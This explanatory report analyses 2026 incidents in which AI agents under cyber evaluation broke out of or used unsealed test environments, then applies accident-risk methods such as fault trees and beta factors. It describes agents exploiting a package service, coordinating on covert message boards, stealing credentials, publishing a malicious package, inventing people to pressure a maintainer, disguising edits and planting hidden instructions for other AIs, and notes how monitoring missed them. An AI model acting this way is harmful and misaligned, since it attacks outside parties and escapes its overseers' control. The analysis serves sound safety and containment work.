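# Joint failures in AI safety testing: reduced safeguards, powerful tools and weak containment

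## Background: accidents that need several conditions at once

In 2026, three Anthropic AI models broke into three organisations' real computer systems during security exercises that should have had no internet connection. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each model was working on a capture-the-flag task, in which the player must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Each ran as an agent, using tools in a loop so that it could act over many steps. The filters that apply when customers use these models were off. The practice network, run by an outside firm named Irregular, had an internet connection that neither company knew about.

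If any one of these conditions were missing, the accident probably would not happen. On a sealed network, an agent searching for its target would find only the fictional one. A model that can write text but not run commands cannot break into anything. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, but its post gives no test result to support this.

An accident of this kind requires a *conjunction of conditions*, meaning that several conditions must all hold at the same time. Each condition can look unlikely or harmless to someone who reviews only that one. The person who approves the tools may be relying on the network being sealed, while the person who sets up the network may be relying on the model behaving safely. Safety researchers have studied such accidents for decades in nuclear plants, aircraft and hospitals, and much of their vocabulary also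 applies to AI safety testing.

### The three conditions

*Reduced safeguards* means that testers have switched off some of the production safeguards, the measures that surround a model when customers use it. The main ones are monitoring and classifiers, separate programs that read a model's inputs, outputs or actions and flag or block dangerous ones. The model may still refuse harmful requests, because developers train it to do so and switching off a classifier does not change that training. Anthropic's three models kept this training. In some tests the company uses "helpful-only" versions without safety training, but it did not use them here.

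Tests vary in how much else they lack. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, those agents lacked the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's products, the system prompts (standing instructions to the model), and a review system in which a second model checks risky actions before they run. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers in the tests described in its *Incident Report* (2026).

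*Powerful tools* means that the agent can act on a computer, not just write about it. OpenAI's test environment offered a shell (a command line that lets a program do most of what a user of the machine can do), Python, a browser and a way to install software packages. This condition also includes the time an agent has to work. OpenAI gave some agents reasoning budgets far beyond those in its products, and found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox, the computing environment meant to isolate it from other systems.

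*Weak environment security* means that the agent can use a path out of the sandbox. The path may be open, as at Irregular, or closed but breakable. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they got through by exploiting flaws in a shared service that supplied software packages. Anthropic emphasizes this difference when it distinguishes its own incidents from OpenAI's. That is a fair distinction between what the models did, but both environments had a way out.

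AISI's case does not fit the definition easily. The institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions close to those of a real attacker, and no agent broke out of the sandbox. OpenAI (2026), in a post on outside tests of its models, contrasts this with Irregular's case, where the connection was a mistake. Internet access is both a tool and a path out, so AISI's single decision to grant it supplied two of the three conditions. The institute had not anticipated that agents would use the connection against real people.

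The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence agency, identifies much the same features. Its *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) classes testing as "higher-risk" if agents have access to code execution, tools, credentials or networks, or if testers have reduced or disabled the model's safeguards. The 2026 incidents met both conditions.

### Why testers switch the safeguards off

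A capability evaluation tests the most a model can do, so evaluators remove the model's safeguards before anyone knows how dangerous it is, even though this can look reckless. If a model scores zero on a hacking test while a classifier is running, it may be unable to hack, or the classifier may have blocked every attempt. The score is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the model can hack.

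OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can discover and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI reports that its production safeguards would have flagged the high-risk answers in this evaluation as unsafe. With these classifiers on, the scores would largely have reflected what the classifiers blocked instead of what the model could do.

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that developers measure what a model can do without safeguards so that they can choose the right ones. A company that does not know whether its model can produce working attacks cannot decide how strong a classifier it needs, and anyone who later gets around the classifier can use the model's full ability. The same reasoning applies to the other permissions. AISI allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and OpenAI gave its models unusually large reasoning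 budgets to find the upper limit of what they could do.

Anthropic says that running without the usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". This condition is demanding because a product relies on classifiers, monitoring, the system prompt and the environment together, while a capability evaluation relies mostly on the environment. That environment has to contain a model whose ability nobody has measured yet, since measuring it is the purpose of the test.

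With the classifiers off, the model still had its own training as a safeguard, and testers had been relying on it. AISI did not tell its agents to leave real people and services alone, because until then it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. It now holds that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that AISI could resume most of its evaluation work after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs its tests. The three changes it had promised do not include a return to testing with the classifiers on.

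### Hazards, barriers and holes

Risk analysts start from a *hazard*, which is a source of possible harm. Here, the hazard is an agent that can break into computers and has the tools to do it. An *initiating event* is the first departure from normal operation, and it leads to harm unless something intervenes. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the initiating event was mundane. The agent could not reach its fictional target, so it looked elsewhere.

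A *barrier* is anything that can keep an initiating event from causing harm. It can be a device such as a firewall, a person who reads the logs, or a rule about who may connect one system to another. Analysts assess a risk by both the *probability* of the harm and its *consequence*. Surgeons seldom operate on the wrong side of a patient, for example, but hospitals still guard against it because the consequence is serious.

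Any barrier can fail, so designers use several so that harm occurs only if they all fail. This approach is called *defence in depth*. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of accident models, traces how the idea entered safety research from nuclear engineering. A nuclear plant has equipment to cool the reactor, automatic systems that respond to pressure and temperature, and a confined space that encloses them all.

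The protection that extra barriers add depends on their *independence*. Two barriers are independent when the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails. Two locks that open with the same key are not independent, because a burglar who has the key can open both. OpenAI drew this lesson from its own incident and now calls for overlapping and independent controls for each security objective, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once.

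In these terms, the three conditions differ in kind. Powerful tools increase the hazard, while reduced safeguards are barriers that someone deliberately removed. Only weak environment security looks like an ordinary failure, although at AISI it was also partly a choice.

The best-known picture of how barriers fail comes from the psychologist James Reason, who sketched the first version with the nuclear engineer John Wreathall in 1987. The version that made it famous appeared in *Human error* (Reason, 2000), which was published for medical readers. Each barrier is a slice of Swiss cheese, and the holes are its weaknesses. Unlike the holes in real cheese, these keep opening, closing and shifting. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and the hazard passes through.

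Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips, mistakes and violations by the people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually brief. Latent conditions come from the decisions of designers, managers and writers of procedures, and may lie dormant for years. Reason adds that these decisions need not be mistaken. This applies to the AI tests, where running an evaluation without classifiers can be sensible and still leave a hole.

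The Swiss cheese model does not explain why the holes line up. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom Larouzee and Le Coze quote, objects that it treats the barriers as independent and attributes the alignment partly to chance. Other critics complain that it does not show how the causes of an accident connect. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a short reference entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives an example. A hospital has three checks against operating on the wrong side: the labels on the X-ray, a mark that the surgeon makes when first meeting the patient, and a last look at the records in the operating room. A single emergency can defeat all three checks. The technologist mislabels the film in haste, the patient is unconscious and nobody marks the site, and the surgeon has no time to look at the records.

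Larouzee and Le Coze think the critics are unfair to Reason because they attack his 2000 drawing and ignore his earlier ones. A 1993 version has a separate arrow for management decisions that weaken the barriers directly, which Reason added after studying many accident reports. He also said that he never meant the Swiss cheese picture as a scientific model that an experiment could refute; its value lies in giving people in different trades something to discuss. This defence is reasonable, but it does not help an analyst estimate how likely the next accident is. If one decision can open holes in several barriers, the analyst needs to find that decision, and the 2000 drawing has no way to show it.

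This omission matters when someone calls an accident rare. OpenAI attributes its agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks in the evaluation, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them off course. These events explain why the agents strayed, while the three conditions above explain why nothing stopped them. By OpenAI's count, no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. Unsolvable or nearly unsolvable tasks were therefore a regular part of the test, and they helped produce the messages. When some events help cause others, they occur together more often than they would if they were independent.

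### Capability, propensity and containment

After an incident, it is easy to confuse capability, propensity and containment. *Capability* is what a model can do given suitable tools and enough time. *Propensity* is how often a model chooses to do something it can do, in specified circumstances. *Containment* is the environment's ability to keep the effects of the model's actions within it.

A capture-the-flag score measures a model's capability, not how often it would attack a real company. The break-ins that Anthropic reported took little skill, since the models got in through weaknesses such as poor passwords and services that required no login. The models differed more in how they responded to mounting signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued, Claude Mythos 5 noticed the signs but reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and an internal research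 model stopped. Anthropic rightly warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Propensity is defined relative to stated circumstances. In AISI's tests, agents went beyond their remit in 10 of 122 runs. That rate applies to a particular mix of models on one kind of task, with the internet open and the cyber classifiers off, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a separate propensity evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell steeply when the model ran with a product's system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools, instructions and limits). Propensity can therefore change a great deal while the underlying model stays the same.

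What needs fixing also depends on how much of an accident one attributes to each of the three conditions. Anthropic judges its incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", which attributes them mostly to weak containment. There is a good case for this, since the prompt had told the models that they had no internet access. But Anthropic is judging its own product, and the same post contains evidence against its view. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Anthropic also concedes that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went to publish a malicious software package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its environment. A sealed network would have prevented the harm in both cases, but it would not have changed either model's propensity to act this way.

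## The 2026 test incidents, condition by condition

The earliest known incident of 2026 took place in January, but nobody recognised it until August. It came to light because Anthropic searched its own test records for anything similar to a much larger incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the companies its models had attacked when AISI's security staff noticed odd traffic leaving one of AISI's tests. OpenAI and AISI ran their own test environments, while Irregular ran one that several AI companies used.

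### OpenAI and Hugging Face

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and nearly all the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate is from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and METR understands that it was neither a helpful-only version nor built to misbehave.

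Besides the classifiers, the system prompts and the review of risky actions, the test lacked OpenAI's programs for checking its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI used these programs mainly on its internal coding agents and not on research tests.

The tool that mattered most was the one for installing software packages. Agents had no direct internet access, so they requested packages through Artifactory, JFrog's package store, which OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory could fetch files from outside, and many of the tests logged in to it with the same credential, so agents in separate sandboxes could see traces of one another there. Starting in May, some agents left each other notes during training runs. The shared credential already let them write files, so they did not need to hack anything to do this.

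Safety analysts call an event a *precursor* when some but not all of the conditions for a serious accident were present. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack on Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. OpenAI describes no response to this.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used the shared credential and a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

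The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic overloaded Artifactory and took it down late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and add-ons that let agents run commands on the service. This time OpenAI took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It brought up a rebuilt version without the shared credential, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The managers responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered.

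OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which is a mild description of what it had found. By 27 June its responders knew that agents under test had a way to talk to each other and a foothold in a shared service, much of what the July attack required. The repair fixed one flaw, but the classifiers stayed off and the agents could still reach Artifactory.

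Just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the restart, agents got back on the internet through a different flaw that nobody had known about. Later that day they set up a new message board by creating folders in Artifactory's cache and writing their messages in the folder names, which required only permission to install packages. On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to go online directly. OpenAI's network controls stopped it, so it went through Artifactory instead.

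OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. By METR's count, roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 later joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task but joined because they expected it to help the group.

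OpenAI and METR give different reasons for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, agents with unsolvable tasks had worked out how to generate the hidden text anyway. But they had also read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the text, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. METR's explanation is better supported because it rests on the agents' messages and reasoning, and because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

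The attack also needed weaknesses unrelated to OpenAI. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Hugging Face's own servers also had flaws. An agent first ran its own commands on one of these servers on the afternoon of 11 July, and less than 13 hours later the agents had administrator-level access across several groups of the company's machines.

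In all, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They took production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. They stored stolen credentials and attack files in an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

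OpenAI did nothing to end the attack because it did not know about it. Many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment around the start of 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and activity on the board fell. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July and announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

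On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity around Artifactory. Agents in a later run were breaking into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, where they read 956 stored secrets. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. It took OpenAI a week from the end of the attack to discover that its own agents were probably the attackers. It told the public on 21 July.

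METR's account has limits, most of which METR acknowledges. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack, did much of the analysis. METR saw no sign that the model lied about what it read, but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR also admits that, while drafting, it kept in mind the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in. OpenAI's handling of the earlier warnings was outside METR's remit, so OpenAI is the only source for that part, although a company has little reason to invent warnings that it missed.

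### Irregular's evaluations

At Irregular the internet connection was open all along, although the prompts said that there was none.

Anthropic counted three incidents in July and now counts four, having added the January case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task. The four incidents took place over seven runs, because four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. In July, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. That search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. It found no other case as serious, though this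 search also depended on a model to recognise the problem.

The models lacked the usual cyber safeguards and had a long time to work, roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work per run. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope or limited where the model could search. Each incident also required a circumstance specific to it.

The Opus 4.7 incident involved a fictional company whose name matched a real domain. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee access a medium-sized company's production database. Irregular usually checks that its invented names are not in use, but it missed this match with a little-known domain. When the model had trouble reaching the fictional company, it attacked the real one. Anthropic reported in July that the model had taken credentials and accessed a database with several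 hundred rows of production data, and called this the most serious impact it had found. It later added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 found that its fictional company's setup instructions for new developers included installing a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package did not exist, and the model published a malicious one under its name. The malicious package stayed up for about an hour, until PyPI's security software removed it, and ran on 15 real systems. One of them was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The model used credentials from that machine to get further into the security company's systems.

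Anthropic's internal research model could not reach its fictional target either. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's web application before it stopped.

Irregular tested other companies' models in the same environment. On 29 July it told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target's. The model found credentials there and used them to operate the site. According to OpenAI, Irregular found that the damage did not go beyond the site's own data. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model also got online during Irregular's testing and compromised an outside organisation.

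Irregular attributes these incidents to a single evaluation scenario and reports a rate of fewer than one incident per 10,000 advanced simulations. The single-scenario claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the three incidents disclosed in July came from three different fictional scenarios. A coincidence of names also does not explain a malicious package on PyPI. Irregular may mean that the incidents shared an open connection, but that would be a fault in the environment, not in one scenario. The rate cannot be checked because Irregular does not give the number of incidents or simulations. A critic quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

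Irregular also argues that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was so poorly defended that most leading models could have broken in. This is a fair point about capability, but it does not explain why the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs and left it in a few, when they had the same skills and the same open connection every time.

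Anthropic has moved away from the view that these were mostly operational failures. In July it accepted its models' written statements that they believed they were in a simulation. After a closer study, including re-running parts of the transcripts, it now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and that they pursued the task recklessly. It still believes that a properly isolated environment would have prevented all four incidents. These views can both be true, in which case the models' propensity to behave this way was one of the conditions for the incidents, along with the open connection.

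Nobody noticed these incidents while they were happening, and the January break-in went unrecognised for about seven months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It had found three incidents by the next day, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything.

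Irregular says the incidents were hard to notice because the logs of a hacking exercise are full of attacks by design, so ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly everything, and because the models usually strayed only after hundreds of steps. This is a good reason why reading the logs might fail, but a weaker excuse for the open connection, which someone could have found before the exercise by checking whether the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic lists that check among the measures both companies could have taken.

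Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Two other METR publications on Anthropic from the autumn of 2026 are easy to confuse with this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on an internal Anthropic document. METR's report of 5 November covers Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research, and *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) describes the report as separate from the hacking investigation. Irregular has promised a white paper on safe cyber evaluations but gave no publication date, according to The Record.

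### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and ran them with the developers' classifiers off. It ran seven models on a new practice network and an existing one to compare the two networks. AISI had fine-grained controls on network access in its other evaluations but had not yet built them into these practice networks.

The agents had more guidance about scope than the models at Irregular did. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and listed several systems as off limits. It gave no rules for using the open internet. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible to solve within its scope. AISI does not think the mistake fully explains what happened, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Out-Law, a legal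 news service, says AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards and the internet access.

Between 25 and 28 July the agents took 19 actions that AISI had not sanctioned. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one Mythos 5 agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. The agent researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to pressure one maintainer into approving the change. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files, some containing harmful code, directly to real people, and tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might follow them.

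As at OpenAI, agents meant to work alone began to help one another. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for using its accounts. Later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. It also exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, but the setup did not work.

AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, largely thanks to people outside the test. A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI admits that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented harm, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

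On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. This was much faster than at OpenAI, where the evaluation continued after the alert of 27 June. But the AISI agent's unsanctioned actions had begun three days before AISI's alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and its general security system caught the agent only because Tor traffic stands out. An agent that had sent the same messages over an ordinary connection might have kept running for longer.

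### Three ways for an environment to fail

OpenAI's agents broke through a closed boundary, Irregular left a connection open by mistake, and AISI opened one on purpose. Only the OpenAI breakout required a previously unknown flaw, so a tester whose models cannot discover new flaws is safe only from that kind of failure. Far weaker models than the one that led the attack on Hugging Face could use the basic techniques that worked from Irregular's environment.

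| Incident | Safeguards off | Tools and time | How the environment failed | What else had to be true | First noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, 8–13 July | Classifiers, product system prompts, action review | Shell, Python, browser, package installation; very large reasoning budgets | Broken through, using previously unknown flaws | Shared package service, message board, exposed credentials, flaws at Hugging Face | By Hugging Face, which announced it on 16 July |
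| Early Claude Opus 4.6 at Irregular, January | Cyber safeguards of released models | Tools on a networked machine; about 10 to 34 hours per run | Left open by mistake | Model could not abort its task | By Anthropic, in August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 at Irregular (four runs) | Same | Same | Left open by mistake | Fictional company shared a name with a real one | By Anthropic, 24 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 at Irregular | Same | Same | Left open by mistake | Scenario named a package that did not exist | By Anthropic, 24 July |
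| Anthropic's internal model at Irregular | Same | Same | Left open by mistake | Model could not reach its fictional target | By Anthropic, 24 July |
| OpenAI model at Irregular | Reduced safeguards | Tools on a networked machine | Left open by mistake | Fictional target shared a name with a real website | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI, 25–28 July | Developers' cyber classifiers | Virtual machine with internet access and freedom to download tools | Opened on purpose | No rules for using the internet; some faulty prompts | By AISI, 28 July |

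## How the probability of a joint failure is calculated

Each row of that table lists several conditions that had to hold at the same time. To estimate how often such a combination will occur, risk analysts break an accident into separate events, estimate the probability of each and combine them. This method is called *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), and engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries developed it in the mid-twentieth century. The main difficulty is working out whether the failure of one barrier makes the next one more likely to fail.

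### Event trees and the product rule

An *event tree* starts from an initiating event and works forward. Suppose that an agent under test cannot reach its target and starts looking elsewhere. Three barriers stand between it and other people's computers: a network that blocks outside traffic, a classifier that blocks attack commands, and staff who watch the run and can end it. The tree forks at each barrier, with one branch for success and one for failure. Three forks give eight paths, and all three barriers fail on only one of them. The probability of that path is

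P(all fail) = P(network fails) × P(classifier fails, given that the network failed) × P(monitoring fails, given that both failed)

This formula always holds, but analysts seldom know the last two terms. Testers usually measure how often a classifier misses an attack, not how often it misses one on a day when the network is also open. If the barriers are independent, the "given" clauses make no difference and the analyst can multiply the three separate failure rates. In an invented example where each barrier fails 1 time in 100, all three fail together 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 of the time, or 1 time in a million.

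Chemical engineers use a simplified version of this, *layers-of-protection analysis*. They multiply the yearly frequency of the initiating event by the failure probability of each protective layer, usually rounded to a power of ten. If agents went looking elsewhere in 100,000 runs a year, the example would give 0.1 harmful runs a year, or one every ten years. A layer counts only if it works independently of the initiating event and of every other layer, so two alarms that read the same sensor count as one. A classifier that testers have switched off fails with probability 1, so including it does not lower the calculated frequency.

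Multiplying the barriers' separate failure rates takes far fewer trials than measuring the joint failure rate directly. To show with 95% confidence that a barrier fails less than 1 time in 100, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure, so three barriers need about 900. To show directly that all three fail together less than once in a million, the tester would need about 3 million trials of the whole system. Multiplying relies on the assumption that the barriers fail independently, which the 900 trials cannot check because each tests only one barrier.

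### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

In a *fault tree*, the analyst instead starts from the accident, which engineers call the top event, and works back to the failures that could produce it. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the procedure for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) still described it as the leading technical source on the subject.

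Two kinds of gate join the events in the tree. Under an AND gate, every event below must happen for the event above to happen. Under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. For independent events, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate adds them and subtracts the overlap, which is so small for rare events that analysts often ignore it.

In the running example, the top event is an attack on an outside system. Four things must all be true for it to happen, so they sit under an AND gate: the agent strays from its task, it has a path out, the classifier does not block it, and nobody stops the run in time. The path out has its own OR gate, because somebody may have left a connection open or the agent may be able to break through a closed one.

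The analyst then uses Boolean algebra to reduce the tree to its *minimal cut sets*. A cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the accident, and it is minimal if removing any one failure means it is no longer enough. This tree has two minimal cut sets of four events each. They share three events, and the fourth is the open connection in one set and the breakable boundary in the other. If both cut sets are rare, adding their probabilities gives a close estimate of the probability of the top event.

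Cut sets are most useful for exposing shared parts. Suppose that the classifier and the monitoring software run on the same server. Each can now fail through a fault of its own or because the server goes down:

(classifier fault OR server down) AND (monitoring fault OR server down) = (classifier fault AND monitoring fault) OR server down

The right-hand side is shorter because the server alone is enough to disable both barriers. The original cut set needs four events, but the shared server adds one that needs only three. If each barrier has a fault of its own 1 time in 100 and the server is down 1 time in 1,000, both barriers fail about 11 times in 10,000. Without the shared server, they would fail together once in 10,000. The server is down less often than either barrier has its own fault, but it contributes most to the risk because both barriers depend on it.

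The engineer Enrico Zio warns in his lectures that analysts who leave out dependent failures risk a "gross underestimation of risk". Zio (2025) separates *common-cause failures*, in which a shared cause disables several components, from cascading failures, in which one component fails and the extra load makes the others fail. His example of a common cause is the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the seal around some electrical cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables, and the plant's operators lost much of the emergency cooling equipment for one reactor. The equipment belonged to several nominally separate systems, but their cables ran through the same space.

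### What independence is worth

An analyst can add a server or a cable tray to a fault tree only after noticing that two barriers share it. If nobody knows how the barriers depend on each other, their individual failure probabilities set only loose limits on the joint one. If three barriers each fail 1 time in 100, the probability that all three fail together can be anywhere from 0 to 1 in 100. It cannot be higher, because all three cannot fail together more often than any one of them fails. If the barriers were independent, the probability would be 1 in a million, which is one ten-thousandth of the upper limit.

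The *beta factor* is the simplest way to allow for shared causes that nobody has identified. Karl Fleming proposed it in the mid-1970s at the reactor company General Atomic, for safety systems with duplicate components. It is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which also disables its duplicates. If a component fails with probability Q, the beta-factor model splits this into βQ for shared causes and (1 − β)Q for causes peculiar to that component. Three components all fail if each has a failure of its own or if one shared cause strikes:

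P(all fail) ≈ ((1 − β)Q)³ + βQ

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0000007 and the second is 0.001. The total is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the probability for independent barriers. Nearly all of it comes from the shared causes.

| Assumption about the three barriers | Probability that all fail | Harmful runs a year, if agents stray in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| They never all fail together | 0 | 0 |
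| They are independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 |
| They have a beta factor of 0.1 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 100 |
| They always fail together | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |

The model also implies that a designer should spend money on making barriers less likely to fail together before adding a third. With a beta factor of 0.1, two barriers fail together about 1.08 times in 1,000 and three fail together about 1.00 times in 1,000, so the third adds almost no protection. If the barriers were independent, it would cut the risk by a factor of 100. Reducing the beta factor from 0.1 to 0.01, by making the barriers less alike or giving them separate staff and equipment, would cut the risk of all three failing roughly tenfold without adding another barrier.

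Fleming's model was meant for duplicates, such as two pumps of the same make. A firewall and a classifier are very different, and the 0.1 in this example does not come from measuring how often they fail together. The beta factor for AI safeguards could be much smaller, or larger if one person configures them all.

### Estimating dependence from plant records

The beta-factor model is crude for groups of three or more components, because it counts a shared cause only if it disables the whole group. The *multiple Greek letter* model adds a parameter for each further component. Gamma, for example, is the probability that a shared cause that has disabled two components also disables a third. If gamma is 0.5 in the example above, the joint probability falls from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000.

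*Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, by O'Connor and Mosleh, credits the *alpha-factor* model to Mosleh and Siu, who proposed it in 1987. The model starts from counts of failure events. Each alpha factor is the share of those events in which a particular number of components failed, such as exactly one or exactly two. Suppose that a plant has pairs of pumps and records 100 failure events, of which 2 disabled both pumps in a pair. The alpha factor for two failures is 2 in 100. The beta factor counts pumps instead of events. It is 4 in 102, because 102 pumps failed and 4 of them failed together with the other pump in their pair. An analyst who confuses the two measures will be wrong by about a factor of two.

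Most of the work is deciding what to count. The NRC gathers its cases from the reports that plants must file and from equipment failure records. Analysts read each report and judge how many components failed from one cause. If the report is unclear, they give a weight to each of several possible interpretations. They then adjust the counts for groups of different sizes and combine them with a *prior*, an initial estimate based on broader experience. In the NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988), this data work comes after the analyst has modeled the system and identified the groups of components that are likely to fail together. A successor guide, NUREG/CR-5485, followed a decade later.

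The estimates vary widely with the type of component and the cause. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, describe current practice at the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, their alpha factor for two failures is about 1.1% overall, 3.5% for environmental causes such as heat or debris, 1.9% for human error and 1.5% for design faults. Priors specific to strainers, which keep debris out of the cooling water, are two to three times the general priors, while those for pumps and generators are 40 to 70% lower than the general priors. An average across different equipment can therefore be very misleading, and an average across things as different as pumps and language models would probably be worse.

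When a component at a plant fails because of a shortcoming in how the operator ran it, the NRC raises its estimate of the probability that the same shortcoming has affected the component's duplicates. According to the NRC's guidance, this adjustment often makes up a substantial part of the assessed risk. Watson and Edwards (1979) analysed data from the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries and found that design and maintenance errors were the main causes of such joint failures. Many of these errors would count as latent conditions in Reason's terms.

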